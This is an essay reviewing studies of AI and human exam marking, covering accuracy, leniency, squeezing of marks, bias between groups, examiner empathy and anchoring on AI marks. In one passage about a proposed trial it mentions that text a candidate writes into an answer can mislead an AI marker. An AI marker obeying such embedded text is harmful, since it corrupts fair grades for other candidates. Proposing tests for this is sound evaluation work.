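Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, got poor results when they used AI to mark mathematics, which might seem the easiest subject for it. They had six set-ups of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude mark about 28 scripts from an undergraduate discrete-mathematics examination with seven open questions. With a strict prompt, the AI's total marks differed from the human totals by an average of about 12 to 18 marks. The researchers thought this marking was too harsh on students with partly correct ideas, so they wrote a more liberal prompt, which reduced the average difference to between 8 and 14 marks.

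The liberal prompt brought the AI marks closer to the human marks but did not always make them better for telling students apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average error on the total fell from 12.66 to 8.00, but its correlation with the human totals also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34. Raising everyone's marks can have this effect if the AI was too harsh before.

The models were surely capable of checking the discrete mathematics in these answers, so the main difficulty was probably deciding how much credit to give an incomplete proof. Mathematicians might also disagree about that, but the study doesn't report how closely human markers agreed on these scripts. The study used only 28 scripts, and the researchers rewrote the prompt after seeing how the first one performed, so the results are best treated as a warning about partial credit.

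### Estonian school-leaving essays

The Estonian study is closest to our history essay. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) used 781 Year 9 essays and 764 Year 12 essays from national trial examinations held in 2024. Two assessors had marked each essay on nine criteria, for a total out of 27. The researchers gave older GPT and Gemini models the official criteria one at a time.

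In Year 9, the best model's total was 2.66 marks away from the average of the assessors' totals. The Year 12 results were much worse. GPT-4.1 gave those essays 4.68 marks too many on average, when the average human mark was about 14. Telling it to be less lenient reduced the excess to 4.27 marks.

In Karjus and colleagues' own table, between 46% and 68% of the AI's totals fell within the range of the human scores in Year 9, and between 36% and 55% in Year 12. This contradicts their conclusion that the models always stayed within that range. The range is also generous, because the researchers add up the lower of the two human marks on each criterion to get the bottom of the range, and the higher to get the top. If one assessor is a mark higher on three criteria, the other is a mark higher on three different ones, and they agree on the rest, their totals are the same but the range is six marks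 wide.

Human marking in the real examination was not very reliable either. In Estonia, two markers independently mark each Year 12 essay, and a third is called in if their marks differ by more than 30%. In 2024, 8.5% of essays needed a third marker. Of the 96 candidates who appealed that year, 60% got a higher mark.

### Does AI mark essays higher?

*AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (Times Higher Education, August 2026) reported the bioscience study. The headline is accurate for that study, but AI does not mark generously everywhere. Kay and colleagues tested each version of ChatGPT in four ways. When it marked many essays in the same chat with only the rubric to guide it, its average was about seven marks above the human average of 66.1. With a new chat for each essay, ChatGPT-4o's average was about the same as the human average, and GPT-5.1 Instant's was 3.6 marks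 lower.

In the American study, 12 of the 18 open-weight models gave lower marks than the human raters on average. On the Estonian Year 9 essays, one Gemini model was 3.66 marks too harsh. An AI that squeezes marks towards the middle of the scale can also look generous on a weak group of candidates and harsh on a strong one, even though it marks both in the same way.

### Why the studies disagree

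The type of work seems to matter a great deal. The computer-science prompts included a reference solution and a breakdown of the marks for each task, whereas a psychology essay has none, and its markers must decide how far a good argument makes up for a missing source. We therefore can't infer much about essays from the best result for code. We also can't infer much about one set of essays from the best result for another, because results differed so widely between the three universities.

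The studies also used different human marks as their benchmark, and some of the models are much older than others.

| Study | Work marked | Human benchmark | Newest models in the main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPRAISE | 761 university psychology essays | One moderated mark | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash |
| Kay and colleagues | 50 university bioscience essays | One marker | GPT-5.1 Instant |
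| Karjus and colleagues | 1,545 Estonian school essays | Average of two markers | GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Habibullah and colleagues | 1,608 students' programming examinations | Average of two markers | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Sapkota and Murshed | About 28 mathematics scripts | Human marks, with no agreement figure | ChatGPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash |

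A single marker is the weakest benchmark. If that person marks inaccurately, the AI's disagreement counts as an AI error. Kay and colleagues admit this problem and suggest comparing the AI with a consensus of several markers instead.

### What human marks can prove

Disagreement between human markers limits how closely even a perfect AI could match their marks in these studies. If two equally good markers have a correlation of *r* with each other, a marker who always gave the true score would have a correlation of √*r* with either of them. Corsi and colleagues cite older research in which first and second markers on compulsory psychology units had correlations between 0.47 and 0.93. If the markers' correlation were 0.47, the perfect marker's correlation with either of them would be only about 0.69. The AI's rank correlation was 0.65 at Cambridge, which is close to that limit. It was 0.36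 at Manchester Metropolitan, which is too low for human disagreement to explain unless the markers there were unusually inconsistent. The researchers couldn't check how consistent the markers were because they had no second marks for these essays.

An AI can also agree with an examiner because it has learned that examiner's personal standard. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) describes models that learned from 1,483 of one examiner's marks and then closely matched that examiner's marking on new answers. When two more lecturers marked the same answers, the average QWK between the human markers was only 0.551, so the other lecturers did not fully share the standard the models had learned. High agreement with the first examiner would be useful if everyone accepted that examiner's standard, but it doesn't show that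 the standard was right.

Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, tested what happens when AI replaces one member of a group of markers. They used 631 German answers in economics and medicine, which two to five people had marked. Replacing one person with the best AI set-up maintained or improved agreement on 91 of 103 criteria. The researchers picked that set-up from 523, so it would probably do slightly worse on new answers. The result is still fair evidence that AI can serve as a normal member of a marking panel, at least for answers of this kind.

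When AI and human marks differ, the human is sometimes wrong. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) re-examined scripts to which Gemini 3.8 Flash and the human grader had given very different marks. On several of them, the AI was right and the human had made a clerical error. A study that treats every human mark as correct would count these as AI errors.

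### Fairness between groups

An AI's marks could agree well with examiners' marks overall and still be unfair to a particular group. Johnson and Zhang's 2024 study of racial and ethnic differences, which Bauckham cited, was an early warning about this. The AI they tested also gave lower marks than people did on average. The models have changed a lot since then, so the study is better evidence of the need to test for bias than of how large the bias is now.

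Removing candidates' names may not be enough to prevent bias. Corsi and colleagues cite research suggesting that models can infer a writer's gender, race or first language from the text, and that bias is strongest when the inference is correct.

The usual test subtracts the human mark from the AI's mark for each candidate and compares the average difference across groups. Suppose the AI is one mark too harsh on native speakers and two marks too harsh on everyone else. Adding one mark to every script would correct the native speakers' marks but leave everyone else's one mark too low.

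Squeezing can create a difference between groups on this test. With the formula used earlier, a group that averages 66 would lose 2.4 marks and a group that averages 58 would gain 0.8, even if the AI had no information about which group each candidate belonged to. The board should therefore also compare the AI marks of candidates from different groups who have the same human mark. If the difference between the groups disappears, squeezing is the likely cause, and rescaling may fix it. If it remains, the AI may be reacting to something in how one group writes. The human marks could also be biased, and an AI that copied them perfectly would still pass the test.

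Researchers can check AI marks without relying on human marks by making two versions of the same essay for the AI to mark. One version might keep the grammar typical of a second-language writer, while the other makes the same argument in standard English. On a history paper where grammar doesn't count, both should get the same mark.

These tests need many candidates. If the gap between AI and human marks has a standard deviation of six marks across scripts, a board would need about 560 candidates in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a one-mark bias. None of the small studies could do this. Habibullah and colleagues had enough students to look for fairly small biases, but collected no demographic data.

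### Tests of newer models

The Estonian and bioscience studies used old models, so their results are probably out of date as estimates of what AI can do. OPRAISE's models date from March 2026 or earlier, and several more have come out since. Its percentages describe how those models did on those essays, and I expect the best current models to do better.

There is some evidence for this, but not much. Rangel and Davalos also tested four commercial models on the first 50 of their essays. Without marked examples or help from the word count, Claude Fable 5.1 reached a QWK of 0.748 and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.734, both about the same as the 0.745 between two human raters. But with only 50 essays, the 95% confidence interval for Fable 5.1 runs from 0.588 to 0.853, so its true agreement could be well below or well above a human rater's.

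A newer model can be worse at marking than the one it replaces. In the same study, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from China, had a QWK of 0.50, while its predecessor, GLM-5.2, had 0.60. A board that updated its model between examination sessions would have to test its marking again, even if the new version was better at everything else.

The finding about squeezing may hold for longer than the exact error figures, because all 18 open-weight models in the November study showed it, including recent ones. Each examination will probably still need separate testing, since the results varied so much between universities and between two examinations at the same university.

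### Evidence for one examination

For our A-level history paper, a board could settle most of this with a trial on one summer's scripts. It would choose the model, prompt and mark scheme beforehand and not change them during the trial. It would select perhaps 2,000 scripts at random, with extra ones near the important grade boundaries and from smaller groups of candidates. Five senior examiners would mark each script without seeing anyone else's marks, and the average of their marks would be the benchmark. The board would also have the mark that an ordinary examiner gave each script in the live examination.

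For each script, it could then calculate

difference = |AI's mark − panel's average| − |ordinary examiner's mark − panel's average|

A negative average would mean that the AI's marks were closer to the panel's than the examiner's were. Before seeing the results, the board should decide how much worse than the examiner the AI could be and still be acceptable. It should do the calculation for whole papers as well as single essays, and count how many candidates would get a different grade from the panel's. It should also check the strongest and weakest scripts separately, because an overall average could hide AI marks that are pulled too far towards the middle.

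The panel's marks can't show why the AI gave the marks it did, so the board would need to alter some essays and see how the AI's marks change. Adding 200 words of repetition or replacing plain words with impressive ones shouldn't raise the mark, but removing the evidence for the main argument should lower it. The board should also test whether text that a candidate writes into an answer can mislead the AI marker, since this can happen.

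Having five people mark each of 2,000 scripts means 10,000 extra markings, or about 43 examiner contracts at the average load. That is a lot for one paper but very little beside a whole summer's marking. The board would need to repeat at least part of the trial the following year with new questions. If the AI did as well as the ordinary examiners two or three years running, with no sign of bias against any group, it would be hard to keep objecting that its marks were not accurate enough for that paper.

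## Whether examiners' empathy and integrity make marks fairer

Even if the AI did well in that trial, a board might want to keep its examiners because of their character. An examiner can feel for a nervous candidate and keep marking honestly when nobody is checking. Whether these qualities make marks fairer depends partly on what "empathy" means, because people use the word for at least three things in marking.

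### Care, understanding and leniency

Suppose our history candidate, short of time, ends the essay with "The treaty made them bitter and he used it." An examiner who cares about getting the mark right reads this carefully, even if it is the last line of the last script of the day. An examiner who understands the sentence has worked out from the previous paragraph that the treaty is Versailles and "he" is Hitler, and sees a compressed point about propaganda. A lenient examiner notices the handwriting getting worse, feels sorry for the candidate and adds two marks.

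| What people call empathy | What the examiner does | Does a mark scheme permit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Reads all the work and thinks again about a doubtful mark | Yes, and the board expects it |
| Understanding | Works out what an unclear or unusual answer means | Yes, if the meaning is there in the answer |
| Leniency | Adds marks out of sympathy | No |

The convention of giving candidates the benefit of the doubt can mean trying to understand an answer or being lenient about it. It is reasonable when the examiner is unsure what the candidate meant. If "he" could be Hitler or Stalin, and the sentence only makes sense for Hitler, the examiner can assume the candidate meant Hitler. But the convention does not apply when the examiner knows the point is wrong and only wonders whether the candidate deserves to lose marks for it.

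Examiners also seem to differ in how readily they give candidates the benefit of the doubt. Greatorex and Bell (2002), in *Does the gender of examiners influence their marking?*, analysed marks from 104 examiners on a GCSE English paper. Team leaders gave about 1.3 marks more than ordinary examiners, where the average mark was about 17. Greatorex and Bell suggest that team leaders are more confident about giving the benefit of the doubt, though experienced examiners may just be more lenient. These were raw marks, before the board adjusted for harsh or generous examiners. Even so, a candidate with an ambiguous answer may have been better off with a team leader. Empathy that the mark scheme permits can still be unfair if some examiners show more of it than others.

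### What examiners feel while they mark

In *Comparing the decision-making processes involved in marking between examiners* (2007), Crisp had six examiners mark 50 scripts from each of two A-level geography papers, one with short and medium-length answers and one with essays. The examiners then thought aloud while marking four to six scripts from each paper. In a further analysis, *Do assessors pay attention to appropriate features of student work* (2008), Crisp counted the examiners' emotional reactions and checked whether each was linked to the examiner's overall judgement of an answer.

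The examiners were far from indifferent. One groaned, "oh no not the flippin' Italian dam again".

| Reaction | Times it occurred | Times linked to an overall judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike or other negative feeling | 73 | 6 |
| Pleasure or sympathy | 44 | 5 |
| Amusement | 29 | 0 |
| Frustration or disappointment | 23 | 4 |

Only 15 of the 169 reactions were linked to an overall judgement. Crisp concluded that in these cases the quality of the geography had usually caused both the feeling and the judgement, rather than the feeling causing the judgement. Examiners also made assumptions about the candidates, such as "this lad knows a lot, likes to write a lot". Of the 26 assumptions that contributed to an overall judgement, 23 were at least partly about the candidate's geography.

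This is encouraging, but people can only say aloud the thoughts they notice. The six examiners also knew that a researcher would study their words, so they may have behaved better than usual. Crisp decided whether a reaction was harmless by reading the transcript, and did not test this by changing the script to see whether the mark changed. She accepts that she could have missed inappropriate influences, and suspects that examiners' marks differ partly because some infer knowledge from an ambiguous answer more readily than others.

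The earlier paper also has weak evidence, from six examiners, that care helps. Those who read thoroughly and made positive comments seemed less likely to mark too severely. This is plausible because a hurried examiner can easily miss a good point in a messy essay.

Walland (2021), in *Remote marking of high-stakes examinations*, interviewed 17 markers and assessment specialists about what makes a good leader of a marking team. In every subject, leadership centred on the shared goal of being fair to students. Morley and Walland base their suggestion that empathy strengthens examiners' commitment on this research, but interviews can only show what examiners believe they are working for, not whether the marks were fairer as a result. An examiner committed to fairness for all students also has a reason to resist sympathy for one of them.

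### Boys' and girls' scripts

Examiners whose feelings about candidates affected their marks might favour one sex. Baird (1998), in *What's in a name?*, tested this with eight A-level chemistry examiners and 16 in English literature. She used 30 scripts in each subject, keeping the content the same but varying the name (male, female or none) and the handwriting (typically male or typically female). She found no bias, and so no reason to remove names. Removing them would not have completely hidden the candidate's sex anyway. According to Tes' *Exam board study finds chance of ethnic bias*, examiners guessed it correctly from the handwriting in 70% of cases.

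An earlier study of A-level English literature by Massey (1983) also found that candidates' sex had no significant influence on their marks. Untidy handwriting had no significant influence either, according to Meadows and Billington's 2005 review of research on marking. Several older experiments had found that teachers gave neater scripts higher marks. Meadows and Billington think that clear mark schemes and standardisation may explain why handwriting influenced exam-board examiners less.

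Greatorex and Bell found no sign in marks from real examinations that male or female examiners favoured candidates of either sex, but they could have missed quite a large effect. Male history examiners gave 1.8 marks more than female ones on average, with a standard error of 1.1, so the true difference could plausibly have been anything from about zero to four marks. Boys also scored three marks less than girls in history. The girls may have written better answers, or the examiners may have been biased, and we can't tell which from the marks of a live examination.

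Meadows and Billington report that examiners in a 1992 Scottish Examination Board study gave higher marks to history scripts they thought girls had written, but Morley and Walland describe the same study as finding no bias. *Blind marking 'does little' to reduce student attainment gaps*, in Times Higher Education, reports that after one university introduced anonymous marking, some gaps between groups of students shrank by 0.6% to 1.5%, while the gap between white and Asian students in coursework grew by 0.3%. Gaps also narrowed in oral examinations, which cannot be anonymous, so something else may have been responsible.

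These studies are better evidence about prejudice than about mercy, because a girl's name gives an examiner no particular reason to feel sorry for her. Researchers could test mercy more directly by adding a sentence such as "Sorry, my dad died last week and I couldn't revise" to half the copies of an essay and comparing the marks. They could also give the same copies to an AI marker, since a model trained on human writing might respond to the sentence too.

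### Teachers who marked their own school's pupils

In New York, sympathy probably changed marks on a large scale. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, studied the Regents Examinations, which pupils need to pass to graduate from high school. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the important cut-offs were 55 and 65. For most of the study period, teachers at the pupil's own school marked the scripts, using a chart that showed how marks converted to a final score.

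If teachers had marked without regard to the cut-offs, the number of pupils at each score should have changed smoothly from one score to the next. Instead, too few pupils scored just below the cut-offs and too many just above. Dee and colleagues estimate that between 2004 and 2010 teachers inflated more than 40% of the scores in core subjects that would have fallen just short, or about 6% of all the tests taken.

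Schools had been required to re-score mathematics and science scripts with scores from 60 to 64. In 2011 the state told schools to stop re-scoring scripts just below the cut-offs, and score inflation fell by about 80%. In 2012 the state moved marking to central sites, where teachers marked scripts from other schools, and the inflation disappeared.

Dee and colleagues argue that the teachers inflated marks mainly out of altruism, to save pupils from the consequences of failing. The evidence for this is indirect. Pressure on schools to improve their results, teachers' performance pay and graduation rules did not explain the inflation, but its extent within a school depended on which teachers marked the examination. Dishonest marking is not always altruistic. Dee and colleagues mention research from southern Italy in which teachers manipulated scores by shirking the work of transcribing pupils'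 answers.

The essays in these examinations already had two independent markers, with a third if their ratings were far apart. That did not stop the inflation, presumably because both markers could work at the same school and want the same result. The markers at the central sites were also teachers, and probably no less kind, but they had no pupils of their own to help. In this case, honest marking depended more on who marked whose work than on the markers' character.

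An English examiner would find it hard to do what the New York teachers did. Scripts are anonymous and divided among examiners, and the board sets the grade boundaries later, so an examiner who wanted to rescue a borderline candidate wouldn't know which candidates were borderline. The risk is greater in a licensing examination with a fixed pass mark, especially if the examiner meets the candidate.

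### Tiredness and the script before

Honest examiners can also be unfair without noticing. In an experiment described by Meadows and Billington, student teachers gave two average essays significantly lower marks after reading five good essays than after reading five poor ones. Practising teachers who marked science reports showed the same contrast effect after reading only two pieces of work. Some experiments suggest that the effect fades once markers have read several essays and settled on a standard.

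In another experiment, Hughes and colleagues warned some markers about the contrast effect, asked others to sort the essays into rough categories before marking, and told a third group nothing about it. The order of the essays influenced all three groups to about the same extent. In a later experiment, model essays didn't remove the effect either. This is a problem for the argument that examiners control their biases. Crisp's examiners may well have set aside an irritation they had noticed, but examiners don't feel a contrast effect as a reaction they need to control, because an average essay just looks worse to them after a strong one.

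The evidence on tiredness is mixed. In one study in the same review, 16 examiners marked writing over seven days, and ten were significantly harsher or more generous on the last day than on the first. But Morrissy examined re-marked scripts from two GCSEs and two A levels and found that how far through a batch the examiner was made no important difference. At least for trained examiners, that counts against Sarpong's claim that markers rely on mental short cuts by about the 40th script.

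AI has a clear advantage here, because a model that marks each essay in a new chat has no previous essay to compare it with and does not get tired. Boards that split papers between examiners already limit this unfairness, because a candidate's whole script is then less likely to be marked after a run of brilliant ones.

### The candidate one mark short

Suppose the pass mark in a licensing examination is 50 and 400 candidates have scored 49. There is a reasonable argument for mercy, because marks contain error. If the typical error is three marks, and these candidates' true scores are spread evenly around 49, about 37% of them have a true score of at least 50. Passing all 400 would mean passing about 252 people who don't deserve to pass along with the 148 or so who do.

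Suppose instead that examiners show mercy in 40% of cases, roughly as in New York. They pass 160 of the 400, about 59 of whom deserve it. They fail the other 240, including about 89 who are equally deserving but had stricter examiners. Discretion therefore has most of the drawbacks of a lower pass mark and also treats identical candidates differently. In New York, the share of at-risk scores that schools inflated ranged from 24% to almost 60%. If 49 is good enough, the board should make it the pass mark for everyone.

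Re-marking a script is better than raising its mark out of sympathy, but the board should choose the scripts carefully. If it re-marks only those just below the pass mark, even perfectly honest examiners will raise the pass rate, because they will correct errors that harmed candidates but not errors that helped them. New York's rule of re-marking scores of 60 to 64 had this fault. It would be fairer to re-mark scripts on both sides of the pass mark, say from 47 to 52, and hide the original mark from the second examiner.

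Pupils who receive mercy can gain a great deal. Using the timing of the New York reforms, Dee and colleagues estimated that an inflated score raised a pupil's chance of graduating by 16.7 percentage points. They also describe a study by Diamond and Persson (2016) of Swedish national tests, which compared pupils whose teachers could push them over a grade boundary with pupils whose scores were just out of reach. An inflated score added between half a year and a year of education. The gains were larger for weaker pupils, and there was some evidence that they earned more later.

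However, some of the New York pupils lost out. An inflated score cut the chance of completing the requirements for a more advanced diploma by 9.8 percentage points. Dee and colleagues think this was because pupils whose scores had been raised to a pass moved on without learning the introductory material properly. A pupil close to dropping out may need the pass, but one who would have stayed at school might have learned more by retaking the course.

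An examiner's kindness to one candidate can also harm other people. If a university has 100 places and that kindness gets one candidate in, another candidate does not get a place. If a medical school passes someone who should have failed, patients may be harmed. Employers may trust a certificate less if they know that some holders didn't earn it. The examiner doesn't see any of these people when deciding to be kind, so sympathy alone is a poor guide to whether the kindness is worth the harm.

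Decisions about hardship need to be separate from marking. In England, a school can ask the exam board for special consideration when a candidate was ill or bereaved at the time of the examination. The board can look at evidence and apply the same rule to everyone. An examiner can only guess at hardship, perhaps from a note on the script, and a candidate who mentions a death in the family may have suffered less than one who says nothing. If the examiner adds marks and the board then makes its own allowance, the candidate benefits twice.

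This arrangement depends on the school knowing about the problem and applying, and it does little for candidates whose hardship has lasted for years. Dee and colleagues report that cameras in Romanian examination rooms reduced cheating but also meant that fewer poor students went on to college. Stricter examinations therefore harm some of the people who already have the least. A government that wants to help them could offer free resits or more teaching, which would help all of them and not only those who happen to get a sympathetic marker.

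AI would not solve this by itself, because the models that pull marks towards the middle would also have passed some candidates who should fail. But a board can measure that error and correct it for every candidate, which is much harder to do with the private sympathies of thousands of examiners.

### Examinations that test empathy

A history candidate gets no marks for being kind, but empathy may be part of what a clinical skills examination is meant to assess, and a student who breaks bad news coldly can lose marks for it. The examiner needs to recognise empathy in the student while keeping any sympathy for the student out of the mark.

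An examiner can find it hard to show empathy and integrity at the same time. Sethi and Hidayat cite research by Sethi on "failure to fail", the reluctance of medical examiners to fail students who ought to fail. An examiner at the bedside can see the student's hands shaking, and may have taught the student. That examiner is in much the same position as the New York teachers, and a doctor from another medical school would be a safer choice.

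It also isn't obvious whose judgement of empathy should count. In *Simulated-patient evaluations during formative interviews predict exam performance better than self-reported empathy*, Carrard, Bourquin and colleagues (2026) found that, among medical students in Lausanne, ratings from the people who played patients in practice interviews predicted later examination results better than either the students' ability to recognise emotions or their own accounts of their empathy. They also note earlier research in which simulated patients, experts and the students themselves gave useful but different views of communication skills, so that one could not replace another.

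Testing an AI marker of empathy is complicated because experts and simulated patients can disagree. If a student says all the recommended phrases in a flat voice, an expert with a checklist may give full marks while the patient does not feel understood. An AI that agrees closely with the expert will then disagree with the patient. If the exam is meant to measure the ability to make patients feel understood, the patient's rating seems the better benchmark, though an expert is still needed to judge whether the medical information was right.

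Ethical conduct is even harder to assess. A station might ask a student to tell a patient about a prescribing mistake. A good performance shows that the student knows what an honest doctor would say, but not that they would say it on a night shift when nobody else had noticed the error. Neither an examiner nor an AI can judge that in ten minutes. Supervisors who have worked with the student for months have better evidence of integrity, but they are also the most likely to be fond of the student, which may bias their judgement.

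### What AI can observe of a conversation

Studies of AI in this field differ in what they measure and in the evidence available to the AI. *AI for Clinical Competency Assessment*, a scoping review, includes studies based on the Empathic Communication and Perspective-Taking Rating Scale, the Medical Interview Rating Scale and a questionnaire on the quality of communication. An AI that agrees closely with examiners on one of these measures might not do so on another.

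| Who or what gives the score | Evidence available | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner in the room | Words, tone, gestures and the patient's reactions | How the patient felt |
| Simulated patient | The experience of being spoken to | Medical errors, and details forgotten while acting |
| AI with a transcript | Words, in order | Tone, silences and gestures |
| AI with a sound recording | Words, tone and pauses | Gestures and eye contact |
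| AI with a video | Most of what the examiner could see and hear | What a gesture means in a particular culture |

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) at Peking Union Medical College Hospital studied how well a language model's scores agree with other ratings of medical students who interview a virtual patient (*Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring in a Voice-Based Virtual Standardized Patient*). The study covers information gathering and communication skills, which need separate figures because a model could be excellent at checking whether a student asked about chest pain but poor at judging how the student asked. A voice-only conversation also leaves out whether the student looked at the patient or sat down beside the bed, so even perfect agreement would not show that AI could replace an examiner at a physical station.

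Sethi and Hidayat mention early attempts to score empathy from video, and want clear evidence and transparent standards before anyone bases a final decision on such scores. A scoring system might, for example, reward "that must be very hard for you" wherever it occurs, and students would soon learn to say it. Human examiners with a checklist can make the same mistake.

*Using GenAI avatars to assess empathy* (Lim and Or, Times Higher Education, 2026) describes a trial in Singapore of an assessment for people who befriend lonely older adults. Candidates talked to an AI avatar of a grumpy, pessimistic old man who rejected their suggestions. An AI system then scored them on empathetic communication, active listening, identifying needs and motivating the man, and human assessors reviewed the results.

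The system rated one candidate incompetent after the avatar got stuck repeating the same phrase. The assessors saw that the candidate had responded reasonably, and cancelled the test. Several candidates tried to build rapport by asking about favourite dishes from Singapore's food stalls. The assessors thought this was friendly and culturally sensitive, but the AI often failed to count it as rapport. The assessors first suspected that an unusually short conversation was a technical fault, but the candidate had run out of questions and the system had recorded the conversation accurately.

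The assessors' understanding clearly helped, and none of these corrections required leniency. The assessors cancelled an invalid test and recognised the purpose of a question about food. Developers could fix both faults by detecting repeated phrases and training the AI on local conversations, and Lim and Or say they used the food examples to improve the model. However, people would still have to discover new faults of this kind.

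Lim and Or report neither an agreement rate nor the number of candidates, so readers can't tell how often the AI and the assessors differed. They say that candidates' responses to silence and negativity mattered more than their words, yet the assessors reviewed transcripts, in which a thoughtful pause and an awkward one can look the same. The AI also scored each candidate before the assessors did. To find out whether trained assessors would have reached the same scores, the university would need some of them to watch the recordings without knowing the AI's scores.

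## Whether people who check AI marks still use their own judgement

An examination board that relies on people to check AI marks, as the Singapore trial did, needs to know how many wrong marks the checkers would leave uncorrected. A checker may not notice that a mark is wrong, or may notice but be unwilling to change it.

### How a conscientious examiner can miss a wrong mark

A simple model of anchoring is

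final mark = examiner's own mark + *w* × (AI's mark − examiner's own mark)

where *w* is 0 if the AI's mark has no influence and 1 if the examiner just adopts it. Take the history essay with an unusual argument, which an examiner thought was worth 17 and the AI gave 12. If the examiner sees the 12 first and *w* is 0.4, the essay gets 15. The gap between the two marks is then three instead of five, so with a three-mark threshold the essay no longer goes to a senior examiner. Anchoring has cost the candidate two marks and also hidden the disagreement that should have triggered a review.

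Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. An examiner with this bias may skip the last page of an essay, assuming the AI has dealt with it. More time might help this examiner, but it probably wouldn't help an anchored examiner, who may read the whole essay and still give a mark too close to the AI's mark.

Language models usually supply comments along with a mark, and these can make checking harder. Suppose an AI gives an essay 12, with accurate comments on its evidence and structure in the language of the mark scheme. The essay deserves 17 because of its unusual argument, which the comments don't mention. An examiner who compares the comments with the essay could agree with them all and approve the 12 without ever judging the essay itself.

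The work also discourages checkers from disagreeing with the AI. Approving a mark takes one click, while changing it means reading closely, choosing another mark and perhaps explaining the choice. If the board pays by the script, careful checkers earn less per hour than careless ones. A checker who has agreed with the AI's last 50 marks also has some reason to expect the next one to be fine.

### The Jisc pilot

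Jisc, a non-profit organisation that supports digital technology in British universities and colleges, came across several of these problems in a year-long pilot that began in September 2025. Jisc's *New findings highlight the benefits of a collaborative approach to AI* draws on 38 colleges and universities that tried three purpose-built tools, Graide, Keath and TeacherMatic. Another strand of the pilot used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. One of Jisc's few rules was that a person had to oversee any AI marking or feedback.

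Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop*, by its AI specialist Tom Moule, describes two ways in which teachers checking AI feedback may fail to use their own judgement. One is "unintentional steering", in which the AI's feedback influences teachers who are supposed to be reviewing it critically. The other is minimal checking, where a teacher glances at the work and the feedback and then clicks "next". Moule first put minimal checking down to a lack of diligence, but came to see a logic in it. The AI was meant to reduce workload, so staff expected to be able to trust it to some extent, and it was hard to see the point of using it if they had to study both the work and the feedback closely.

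Jisc collected these observations through group sessions, feedback forms and individual conversations. It gives no figures for how often the AI steered teachers or how many wrong marks they approved. The pilot is therefore good evidence that practitioners worry about these problems, but an exam board can't use it to estimate how common the problems are.

Moule reports that "dual marking", which Jisc also calls parallel marking, is a successful remedy. The teacher reads the work and makes notes before seeing the AI's feedback, then comments on the AI's draft. The AI uses the notes and comments to write a second draft. To save time, the teacher concentrates on the work's overall effectiveness and a few standout features, while the AI checks the work against the marking criteria and writes up the detail.

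That is a sensible way to produce feedback, but it would not protect a mark in a high-stakes examination, because the mark depends on the criteria and this method leaves those to the AI. The examiner would need to settle on a mark, not just write general notes, before seeing the AI's. The AI also wrote the second draft after reading the teacher's notes, so the draft isn't an independent opinion, and a board could not count its agreement with the teacher as a check on either of them.

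Graide suggests comments by finding similarities between a student's work and earlier work that the same teacher commented on, without using a large language model. The teacher then checks that the suggestions match their previous judgements. Moule compares this to a master checking an apprentice. This method should keep a teacher's comments consistent, but if the teacher has always undervalued unusual arguments, the suggestions will repeat that error and look right to the teacher.

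In Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026), Moule recommended clearly separating the person's role from the AI's, with the person doing whatever needs most expertise. He suggested that the benefit might be richer feedback for the same effort rather than time saved. Jisc considers formative assessment, which helps students while they are still learning, the most effective and least risky use of AI. According to Student Voice AI's *Jisc’s pilot reflections favour formative uses of AI feedback* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells software for analysing student comments, the report that brought the pilot's evidence together on 3 November 2026 came to a similar view, favouring limited tasks, such as expanding a teacher's notes, with the teacher still making the judgement.

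### A wrong mark shown to 1,339 teachers

The best experimental evidence comes from Greece. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 teachers a pupil's five-answer exercise, already marked 5 out of 10, and a list of which answers were right. The fair mark was 8 in one version, where four answers were right, and 2 in the other, where only one was. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI system, then asked what mark the exercise deserved.

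When the 5 was too harsh, teachers' own marks differed from the fair mark by an average of 1.4 if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.6 if they thought AI had. After adjustment for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics, the difference was 0.30 marks (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). Goulas and colleagues describe this as a 22% larger gap from the fair mark, while the unadjusted averages differ by about 14%.

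When the 5 was too generous, the averages were 1.9 marks for the colleague and 1.8 for the AI. That difference was not statistically significant, but its interval was wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks.

The AI label matters less here than how much of the error remained under either label. The suggested mark was wrong by three, and the teachers had a list that showed this, but their own marks were still wrong by between 1.4 and 1.9 on average. An average *w* of about a half could mean that most teachers moved halfway, which would be anchoring, or that half of them left the 5 alone and the rest corrected it fully, which would look more like automation bias.

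Every teacher saw a suggested mark, so we don't know what they would have given without one. Some might have given a 3 or 4 anyway, out of kindness, to a pupil with one right answer. The teachers were answering a survey about an invented pupil in return for a 50-cent donation to charity. They might take more care with a real candidate, though a real essay doesn't come with a list of what is right and wrong in it.

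The researchers' explanation is less convincing than the main result. They argue that teachers left the harsh AI mark unchanged because they thought the AI was competent. Yet they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both versions. The teachers gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so the ratings may partly reflect those choices.

The AI label had an effect on harsh marks even though the teachers were generally sceptical about AI. Their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.0 on a scale from −5 to +5. The effect was clearest among teachers who were younger than 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, but the differences between groups were too uncertain to use in choosing checkers.

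This matters for the strongest candidates because the general-purpose models that squeeze marks towards the middle give the best essays marks that are too low. If the Greek result applies to examiners, an AI label would make them less willing to raise those marks.

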